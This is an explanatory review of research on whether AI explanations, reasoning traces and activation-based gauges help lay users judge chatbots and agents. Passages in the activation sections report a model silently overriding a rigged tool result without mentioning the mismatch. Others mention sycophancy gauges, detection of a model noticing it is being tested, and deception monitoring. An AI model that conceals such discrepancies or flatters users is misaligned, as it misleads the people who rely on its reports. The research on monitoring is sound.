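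On average, adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no reliable difference to how well the person and the AI did together. Some explanations may help while others harm, and all these experiments predate models that display pages of reasoning. Still, anyone who expects an explanation to improve decisions needs to say how it differs from the ones tested.

### The errors that readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers a picture and description of one social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail).

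Participants reported an error in 39 per cent of cases with a missing step, 69 per cent with a contradiction and 66 per cent with an invented detail. But they also reported one in 15.5 per cent of cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the correct reports were probably luck. If the same share of people would object to anything, the share $p$ who really noticed a missing step satisfies

$$p + 0.155\,(1-p) = 0.394$$

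which gives about 28 per cent. The same correction gives 63 per cent for contradictions and 60 per cent for invented details.

A missing step is hard to notice because nothing on the page shows it, whereas a reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture. Missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models, affecting roughly 56 to 68 per cent of it. They acknowledge that readers may have regarded some of the planted omissions as too obvious to mention.

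Having another model check the reasoning first is only a partial solution. A model told to look for errors in general found 31 per cent of the missing steps. When told to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90 per cent, but it also flagged half of the sound reasoning as flawed.

People who agreed with the verdict usually trusted the system too (a correlation of 0.82). Those who missed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 from people who saw sound reasoning, while those who reported the error gave it 1.99. This doesn't show that agreement makes people careless, because everyone answered the question about errors first, and somebody who has just reported an error will naturally report less trust. People can also agree with a moral verdict for their own reasons, regardless of the model's. Still, a system loses almost no trust over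 errors its users miss, so high trust is poor evidence that they have checked anything.

People were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident (40.5 per cent, with phrases such as "without doubt") than when it sounded tentative (50.4 per cent, with words such as "might"). Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include people who saw sound reasoning, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms, though the effect was largest when the reasoning was missing steps.

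### Full reasoning, summaries and bare answers

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people answer ten logic questions of the kind used in American law school admissions, with an AI that got five of them right. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and a third saw the full reasoning and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

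Neither display of reasoning raised scores, although the researchers had expected both to. People who saw only the answer got 6.18 questions right on average, those who also saw a summary of the reasoning got 6.11, and those who saw the full reasoning got 5.46 (*d* = −0.54 compared with the answer alone). All three groups thought they had got about eight right, so those who saw the full reasoning were unaware that they had done worse. Confidence was also a poor guide to whether a particular answer was right, since people were only 5 to 7 points out of 100 more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

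The result for full reasoning is hard to interpret because the third group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The other groups used GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models scored the same, but the smaller model's reasoning may have been harder to follow, and the button was another difference. The summary and the answer alone are easier to compare because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 out of 5 without improving scores.

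Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested high school graduates who mostly couldn't check the AI's answers themselves. Each person got eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

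| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These results are more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion that they persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 54 to 47 per cent. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be chance. The idea is promising but needs a larger test.

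Full reasoning therefore seems to have helped in the exam experiment and harmed in the law school one. One possible reason is that the law school participants had to work out an answer themselves, which several screens of someone else's reasoning can make harder, while the exam participants only had to accept or reject an answer. A model's raw reasoning is also not written for readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the traces that were most useful for training other models were also the ones people found hardest to understand and most tiring to read.

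### The same reasoning in different formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out reasoning in a study of 50 people recruited through university classes. Each person saw all six formats on three problems. One problem tested whether they could follow the structure, another whether they could find a planted error, and the third whether they would rely on the reasoning.

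| Format | Preferred overall | Planted error located | False alarms | Willingness to rely, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
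| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |

People noticed a change of approach slightly more often with the elaborate formats (64 per cent of cases with the template and 60 per cent with the plan) than with plain steps (58 per cent). But they disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer, whatever the format. Agreement ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores measure only agreement among readers, who could agree and still be wrong.

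People located errors best with plain steps. Each person judged each format only once in this part, so the false-alarm rates probably reflect about two mistakes for plain steps and five for plans, too few to separate the two formats. The gap in locating errors is more convincing, at roughly 21 out of 22 compared with 12 out of 21. People also rated plain steps highest for reliance and ease of understanding, but those ratings came from a separate problem, so they can't show whether people relied more on sound reasoning than on flawed reasoning.

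Different layouts may suit different tasks. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned a model's reasoning into a map of short statements in boxes, with lines showing which statements support or oppose others. Their 204 participants saw either the map or ordinary text with the same content, and worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. They answered each puzzle, read the reasoning and could then change their answer. In 5 of the 15 puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

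On verbal puzzles, the map made people follow wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often, but they found it less satisfying and more work. On visual puzzles, people liked the map more than the text, but it made them reject right answers 19 points more often and correct wrong ones 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues think the map fits a logic puzzle because its lines correspond to steps of the argument. To check a claim about shapes, the reader has to look back at the picture, and participants asked for highlighting in the picture itself.

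### Explanations made for ordinary readers

All these formats present the model's reasoning from beginning to end, but a person with a complaint usually wants to know about one thing. A contrastive explanation says why the model did one thing instead of another and leaves out whatever doesn't help explain the difference.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of a robot that fetches its own staff card so it can get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was not in her office. If someone asks why the robot took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough: the robot had its own card and preferred to use it. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, an older design in which the programmer writes out the agent's goals and plans as a tree. Software can read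 the reasons directly from this tree, which agents built on language models don't have.

Winikoff tested the explanations with people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. People who got contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who got full ones. For the pancake robot, the median trust ratings were 3.5 and 3.0 out of 5, respectively. People who got no explanation did not differ reliably in trust from either group. In two of the six scenarios, they were more confident than people who got a full explanation that the system had acted correctly.

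The study measured trust, belief in the system's correctness and self-rated understanding, but it didn't test whether people could catch a faulty action. It therefore doesn't show whether the extra confidence was a good thing, and the result may not count against explanations. A long explanation might lower confidence by boring people or by making them think more carefully.

How well a contrastive explanation works also depends on which alternative it uses. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, and people preferred the full explanation. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness, since a true statement can hide a mistake that another would expose.

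*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, by Merhout and Inclezan (2026), applies the same idea to an agent that schedules hospital nurses. The agent receives penalty points for each rule it breaks. It gets 3 for ignoring a nurse's preference and 7 for putting one nurse on a shift that needs three. When someone asks about an assignment, the program checks what would have happened without it and reports any rule the alternative would have broken. The answer names the rule, so a nurse could dispute it, for example by saying "I never asked for day shifts." The researchers surveyed people about the explanations. Such a survey can show whether people find the explanations clear, but not whether they would catch a bad schedule.

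Conversation is another way for readers to ask about what puzzles them. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took an existing system that answers questions about a predictive model and replaced only the part that handles the conversation. A language model now interprets each question, chooses one of 11 functions (such as "What if this input were different?") and puts the result into words. In a study with 30 people, users completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns than with the old version. The underlying explanations were the same, so making it easier to ask questions seems to help people get more out of them.

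The experiment compared two chat systems, so it doesn't show that chatting works better than reading. In tests, 6 to 9 per cent of the language model's replies did not faithfully reflect the function's result. The system also explains single predictions, not what an agent did over a whole run.

### "This makes sense to me"

Developers often ask users whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In the exam experiment, people said yes for 83 per cent of the arguments in favour of an answer but only 56.5 per cent of the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the arguments afterwards to justify the answer, so they didn't describe the process that readers felt they understood.

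In the same experiment, that feeling was only a weak guide to whether an answer was right. Working back from the published percentages, the AI was right in about 55 per cent of the cases where people found its full reasoning helpful, and 44 per cent of those where they didn't. Yet people relied on the feeling heavily, accepting 87 per cent of the answers whose reasoning they found helpful and 36 per cent of the others. Their judgements were more accurate when they found the reasoning unhelpful (67 per cent, compared with 56 per cent), mainly because they were more willing to reject wrong answers.

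A text can make sense to a reader because it is well written, because it reaches a conclusion the reader already holds, or because it is correct. Fernandes and colleagues found some evidence for the first reason. People who enjoyed using the AI more tended to overestimate their own scores more, which is consistent with readers mistaking easy reading for understanding the problem. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be wary of explanations that people find pleasant and to test them on wrong answers as well as right ones.

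### When checking an explanation is worthwhile

Lim and colleagues cite two earlier papers that help explain many of these results. Fok and Weld argued that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people do so only when it takes little enough effort. An explanation is therefore most useful when checking it takes much less effort than redoing the task.

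Suppose an agent lists the cheapest fares it found for a family's journey and reports that they come to £612. The family can check the total in a minute by adding up the list, but to find out whether cheaper fares exist, they would still have to search again, which might take an hour.

The experiments partly support this. The argument map's benefit appeared only on hard verbal puzzles, where starting again takes a lot of effort. It also appeared mainly among people who say they enjoy effortful thinking, though that comparison was exploratory. In the exam study, people who thought they could solve a problem given more time judged 64 per cent of answers correctly with arguments for and against, and 47 per cent with no explanation. People who already knew the answer did best without any explanation (80 per cent), presumably because they didn't need one. These subgroups were small.

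Easy checking can also mislead people if they check the wrong thing. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, cite a study in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones persuasive. A highlighted fact may be in the question even though the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Conklin and North propose a workspace where users can inspect and revise a model's reasoning, and they plan to count the wrong advice people accept and the right advice they reject.

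The error must also be visible in the text, as the wrong purchase date would be in a record sent to the kettle customer. The aquarium teacher's problem was harder because the error was an omission, the kind that readers are worst at noticing. Stating the assumption about residency would let the teacher check it. These experiments didn't test whether stating an assumption helps readers catch more omissions, but the gap between 28 per cent for missing steps and about 60 per cent for invented details suggests that it's worth trying.

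## Experiments that show people a model's internal state

A model generates its explanations the same way it generates any other text, so an explanation can leave out an assumption that affected the model's answer. Displays of internal state are based instead on the model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it processes text. Since 2024, researchers have shown these displays to chatbot users and measured the effects.

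### Turning activations into a gauge

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built gauges for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each gauge needs a trait vector. For empathy, the steps are:

1. Write pairs of system prompts, which are the standing instructions a chatbot gets before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for compassion and the other for detachment.
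2. Run the model with both prompts on the same questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job, and save the activations during each response. Five pairs and 40 questions give 400 responses.
3. Have another language model grade the responses, and drop any that don't show the intended trait.
4. Average the activations of the compassionate responses, do the same for the detached ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the trait vector, $v$.

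To score a live conversation, the software takes the current activation, $a$, and works out how far it extends in the direction of $v$:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in $a$ and $v$ and adds up the results. The bottom is the squared length of $v$. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the compassionate responses average (3, 2) and the detached ones (−1, 2), so $v$ = (4, 0). If the current activation is (2, 1), then

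$$s = \frac{2 \times 4 + 1 \times 0}{4^2 + 0^2} = \frac{8}{16} = 0.5$$

The activation extends half the length of $v$ in the empathy direction. Its second number doesn't affect this length, because the two sets of responses had the same average for that number.

The software then divides the score by the most extreme score from simulated conversations that pushed the trait as far as possible. If that maximum were 0.8, a score of 0.5 would appear as about 63 per cent. This means 63 per cent of the highest simulated score, though users could easily mistake it for a 63 per cent chance of an empathetic reply. The software also takes its reading at the end of the user's message, before the model starts writing, so the gauge forecasts the reply rather than measuring it.

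### A dashboard of guesses about the user

The earliest of these experiments showed people what a model had inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window for the open-weight chatbot Llama 2 13B. A side panel shows the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers found these guesses in the model's activations using linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a direction in the activations. They trained the probes on invented conversations in which language models played users with known characteristics.

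On invented conversations held back from training, the best probes chose the right category 94 to 98 per cent of the time. They were less accurate with real people. Nineteen participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, and after six turns the panel was right about their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't ask about socioeconomic status. Averaged over all turns, the panel was right more often for men (70 per cent) than for women (59 per cent), but with only 19 participants, this difference is uncertain.

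A wrong guess could still be informative. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed him why: the model had classified him as female. The aquarium teacher needed a similar display of the unstated assumption that was shaping the result. But TalkTuner could show only the four characteristics its designers had picked, and residency wasn't among them.

Users could also change the chatbot's guesses about them. Setting the gender to "male", for example, directly altered the activations, and the chatbot then answered again. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses this way. When one asked for a 10-day Maldives itinerary and moved the status setting towards "low", the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A woman who got better answers with the gender set to "male" said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

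This is a counterfactual explanation that users can test themselves, without relying on the model's own explanation. A separate check supports the idea that the controls worked as intended. The researchers generated answers to 30 questions for each characteristic under opposite settings, such as older adult and adolescent. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right settings in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. The directions that were best for reading a characteristic were less effective for changing it (80 to 93 per cent), so an accurate gauge doesn't necessarily measure the part of the activations that most affects behaviour.

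The participants were mostly students and researchers, and all had used chatbots before. The study did not test how many planted biases people found with and without the panel, so it can't show whether the panel helped them find more than they might have by typing "I'm a man" and asking again. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing what the model had inferred about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were right. That makes some sense for advice on clothes, but a refund agent could correctly guess a customer's age and education and still look up the wrong order.

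### Predicting what a chatbot will be like

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a display of the chatbot's character instead of the user's. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and asked them to write the system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support. The participants predicted how strongly their prompt would produce various traits. About half then saw a wheel-shaped chart with a wedge for each trait, where a longer wedge meant a higher score. Everyone chatted with their chatbot for 10 minutes and could revise the prompt.

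The researchers could compare predictions with scores for 15 traits, and on average people misjudged 11 of them. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores showed, and less sycophantic and much less serious. Their predictions rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, so people were roughly right about which prompts would produce more of a trait but wrong about how much.

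"Misjudged" means that people disagreed with the gauge. Nobody checked whether the chatbots' replies were closer to people's predictions or to the gauge's scores. The gauge came from a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B. In the researchers' own checks, it tracked empathy and formality well, sycophancy only moderately and hallucination poorly. They also warn that converting people's ratings to the gauge's scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

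The display had little effect on what people did:

| Outcome | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character, out of 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust after the chat, out of 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (*d* = 0.46, *p* = 0.042). The finished chatbots had similar traits in both groups, and people who saw the wheel were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They still rated the wheel's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05.

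Even the trust result is uncertain. The group that saw the wheel reported slightly more trust even before the chat, and the change in trust during the chat did not differ reliably between the groups. The trust result was also the only one of ten such comparisons to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. At most, the wheel raised trust without improving judgement, as summaries of reasoning did in the law school experiment.

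One participant's comment is more encouraging. They had asked for truth and honesty, the wheel indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritising those qualities, and "then the bot presented false information." One case can't establish that the wheel generally gives such warnings, but a larger test could check. The researchers suggest that an emotional-support chatbot may have been too easy a task, since most sensible prompts would produce something acceptable.

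### A gauge that moves during the conversation

Karny and colleagues' 2026 experiment used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 246 participants from Prolific. In each of two sessions, participants read a chatbot's system prompt, predicted six traits, chatted with it for 10 minutes and then rated its behavior. One chatbot was a helpful assistant, while the other was outspoken and willing to play any character.

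Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people still had none, 85 saw a wheel calculated from the system prompt alone, and 80 saw a wheel that updated after every message. The updating version also had a chart of how a trait had changed over the conversation and an alert for the trait that had just changed the most.

The researchers measured how far people's ratings were from the model's scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate each person's error, they squared the difference between rating and score for each of the six traits, averaged the squares and took the square root. Someone who missed every trait by 0.6 would have an error of 0.6, which was about the average in the first session.

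In the second session, people with either display had lower errors than people without one. On the main measure, which compared ratings after the chat with the average score over the conversation, the effect was *d* = −0.36, where a negative value means the display reduced the error. If errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a display did better than about 64 per cent of people without one. For predictions before the chat, the effect was *d* = −0.49. The updating wheel beat the fixed one on the main measure (*d* = −0.32), but not when the researchers compared ratings with the first or last score. The displays helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot, which was harder to judge.

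The evidence on overconfidence is weaker. Among people without a display, ratings of their own ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale between the start and end of the study, while people with a display showed no reliable increase. But a reliable change in one group and not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Trust also rose among people without a display, the reverse of the pattern in the earlier study, so these displays have had no consistent effect on trust.

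In the first session, chatting with the chatbot made people's ratings less accurate. With the assistant, the average error rose from 0.57 for predictions from the system prompt to 0.63 after 10 minutes of conversation. With the role-playing chatbot, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71. Karny and colleagues conclude that a model's text is a poor guide to its internal state. But people who have just read several replies should know more about the chatbot's behaviour than people who haven't, so it's also possible that the scores don't match the behaviour very well.

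### What the scores measure

MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) describes the team's earlier interface as one that "lets everyday users glimpse inside an AI's neural network". Whether this is useful depends on what the scores mean.

To check the newer gauges, Karny and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write system prompts that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 10, with ten prompts per level. When they plotted the scores against the levels, a straight line accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in every trait (an R² of 0.90 or more). For the earlier gauges, R² ranged from 0.34 for hallucination to 0.90.

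So when somebody instructs this model to be more empathetic, its empathy score rises almost in step. This is a real improvement, and a gauge without this property would be useless. But several things could still be wrong:

- **The replies might not match.** Three people read 60 of the prompts and put them within about one point of the intended level on average. They rated the prompts, so this doesn't show that a higher score comes with a more empathetic reply.
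- **Drift might look different from obedience.** The test used explicit instructions. A chatbot that slowly becomes more flattering over a long chat has had no such instruction. In simulated conversations, messages written to draw out sycophancy from the assistant raised its score by only 0.06, while messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66.
- **The zero could be in the wrong place.** Adding the same amount to every score leaves R² unchanged, but the display labels a positive score "empathetic" and a negative one "unempathetic". In the worked example, an activation of (0.5, 2) is closer to the detached average than to the compassionate one, yet its score is 0.125, so the display would label it "empathetic". The formula doesn't correct for this.

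The problem of the zero may matter in practice. One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. The replies read as supportive, and the participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating of +1. But the empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the rating counted as a large error. The model may have been in an unempathetic state while it wrote kind words, or the score may have been wrong. Either way, the words seem more important than the internal state to somebody who wants advice on making friends.

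Another participant asked about national politics and retirement savings, and the empathy score averaged −0.46. That participant watched the wheel closely, rated the chatbot −0.4 and was among the most accurate in the study. The score may partly reflect how emotional the user's question is, though two conversations can't establish this.

The main result has a similar problem, because the display and the marking scheme used the same scores. Even if the wheel had shown random numbers, people who saw it would have given ratings closer to those numbers than people who didn't. This applies most to the predictions, since participants could see the wheel while filling in the form. Karny and colleagues describe that measure mainly as a comprehension check. For the ratings after the chat, they argue that people had to combine many readings into an overall judgement and couldn't simply copy one. That's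 a fair point, and it shows that ordinary users can follow a changing display and sum it up. To show that they also understood the chatbot's behaviour better, the study would have needed an outside standard, such as independent readers' judgements of the conversation or a test of whether people can predict the next reply.

An inaccurate display could do more harm than no display. Karny and colleagues point out that a low toxicity reading on a toxic model would mislead users, and that a company could make the display understate its chatbot's flattery so that the chatbot's answers look more trustworthy. The users who did best in the experiment by relying on the wheel would be most at risk.

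None of these three experiments showed people a deliberately inaccurate display of a model's internal state, and evidence from older displays is not reassuring. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model. Some maps look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything, yet users still treat the highlighted areas as causes of the model's output.

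### Tools built for researchers

Anyone with a browser can use Neuronpedia, an open platform, to explore the features of some models. Features are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as superheroes. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of these directions. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another to produce an output. Karny and colleagues describe both Neuronpedia and circuit tracing as tools for people with a technical background.

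An example from Anthropic shows what circuit tracing can add to a log. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A log would show the mismatch but not why it happened. The circuit trace indicated that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this answer outweighed the tool's result. A customer could use the log to show that an agent had ignored a tool's output, but would need an expert to produce and interpret the trace.

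Simpler versions of these tools have mostly been tested with students. The 12 people who tested *ConceptViz* (2025), a visual tool for exploring features, were all computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports a test with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had novice or intermediate experience with language models. The students rated a heatmap showing which inputs had influenced the output lowest for ease of use.

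Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens for people with no background in AI research. For each layer of the model (a stage of processing), the tool shows the words closest to the intermediate activation. Users can also drag an activation from one prompt into another. If they copy one from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the Colosseum, the model may complete the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", which shows that the activation carried the location.

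In an experiment with 61 people from Prolific, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool. PatchLens users experimented more, and 21 of them wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one Transformer Explainer user. They also found their tool slightly less demanding. But they answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions about language models correctly, compared with 8.7 for the other group. The interval for this difference of 1.2 runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers to 0.3 more, so PatchLens might have taught less and is unlikely to have taught much more.

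PatchLens users nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to know more, but the ratings didn't reflect the difference in knowledge between the groups. The questions covered how language models work in general, such as whether confident answers are correct, and didn't test whether people could explain a particular mistake.

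### Translating activations into sentences

Gauges and feature maps show users only the concepts that someone has already chosen. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether that model has detected that it is being tested.

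Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drop the question and use a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One receives an activation and writes a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a closer copy. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents one shared reader that can explain activations from several model families.

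These translations can reveal assumptions that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The translations mentioned Russian long before the reply, as though the model had assumed that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A gauge for six traits would not have shown this assumption. In principle, a translation could also reveal an assumption about residency.

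But the translations contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They split the translations into single claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text the original model had been reading. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a translation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names.

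Some of the unsupported claims may still be true of the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit, which had not yet appeared in the text, so a check against the text alone could count it as an invention. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts worked.

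The descriptions carry useful information despite the errors. A language model given only the descriptions could answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or sentiment, with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. Both teams found that descriptions became more informative with training. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, but it rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models. Lek and colleagues propose a different training method that limits the rise.

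Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. This works for researchers looking for ideas to test, but it's much less useful in a dispute, where the details usually decide the outcome. If a description of the refund agent's activations mentioned "an order for a kitchen appliance in early spring", the theme would be right, but the customer would still need the log to learn the exact date the agent had used.

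It can also be hard to tell where a statement came from. The usual objection, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls "text inversion", is that the reader model may reconstruct and restate the text that the model was processing, without revealing anything about what the model did with it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also raises the possibility that an explanation reflects the reader model's processing rather than that of the model under study. Asking the reader model questions can make this worse. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering versions, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction, and the reader model could build a false answer around a cue in the question.

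The public can try some of these translations through Neuronpedia, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* introduces the method as a way of understanding what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Lay readers may take that literally, although the research paper acknowledges that nobody can check a translation by observing the model's beliefs directly. The tests of the method used language models, AI auditing agents and the researchers as readers. No experiment seems to have asked lay users to work with the translations, so nobody knows whether people would treat them as rough clues or as reliable accounts of what the model thinks.

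### From chatbots to agents

All three experiments with dashboards and gauges used chatbots running on open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). None of the chatbots bought anything, sent an email or decided a claim. The experiments measured ratings, reactions and the wording of prompts. No participant had to catch an agent's mistake, stop an action or get a decision changed.

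These displays would be harder to use with agents. A 10-minute chat produces perhaps a dozen readings per trait, while the typical coding session described earlier had 59 actions, and a gauge could move at each one. Translating activations also takes a lot of computation. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone would have to choose which moments to translate, and might leave out the one where the agent used the toaster order.

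The traits might also be the wrong ones to monitor, since an agent can read the wrong date while every personality gauge looks normal. Even a gauge for uncertainty would help only if the model detected that something was missing. Karny and colleagues suggest that future dashboards could monitor agents for deception during long tasks, but they haven't tested this.

The researchers could read activations because they ran open models on their own machines. Most commercial products show only the output, so a customer who wanted to see an agent's internal state would depend on the company to record it, choose the traits and build the display. In a dispute, the company would control both the evidence and the tool that produced it.

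A first experiment with agents could plant errors in some of an agent's finished tasks, as the trace studies did. Lay users would review the tasks with a real gauge, a sham gauge showing plausible but random readings, or no gauge. The researchers would count the errors users caught and the correct results they rejected. If the sham gauge raised trust as much as the real one and neither helped users catch errors, the case for putting such gauges into products would be weak, even if users liked them.

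## Audits of the documents that the public can read

Someone who is deciding whether to use an agent, or who has been refused a refund by one, can usually consult only what companies and outside researchers have published about it. People can learn from these documents what to expect and where to complain, but the kettle customer could not have learned from them which order the agent had looked up. Most of the evidence about the documents comes from audits of what they contain. Far fewer studies examine what readers gain from them.

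### Five formats and four questions

A lay user has at least four practical questions about an agent: what it can do, what it will ask the user before acting, how to stop it, and whom to complain to. The last is usually the most pressing for people affected by an agent's actions.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the **model card** in 2019 as a record of a page or two. It gives a model's purpose, recommended uses and test results, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) compared the standard version to a summary of an academic paper, and another thought it was ideal for an engineer. A **system card** covers more of the testing and the risks, and can run to more than a hundred pages. An **agent card**, as used here, is a structured entry that outside researchers compiled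 about one agent. (Some developers use the same name for a file that agents exchange.) A **consumer label** takes its layout from food packaging or energy ratings, and a **help page** gives instructions to a product's customers.

| Format | What can it do? | What will it ask me first? | How do I stop it? | Whom do I complain to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's abilities, not the agent's | No | No | Sometimes a contact for technical questions |
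| System card | Yes, if it covers the agent | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Agent card | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes | Not in the main index of agents |
| Consumer label | In a line or two | It could | It could | Yes, on the best designs |
| Help page | Yes | Usually | Usually | The company's own support team |

Help pages do well here, but companies write them for their own customers. If an insurer's agent rejected a policyholder's claim, the policyholder would find little of use on the help page of the company that built the agent.

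### What the public can find out about 30 agents

The most thorough audit is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026). It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents that people can set up without programming, chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve are chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five operate a browser, phone or computer, and 13 automate work inside businesses.

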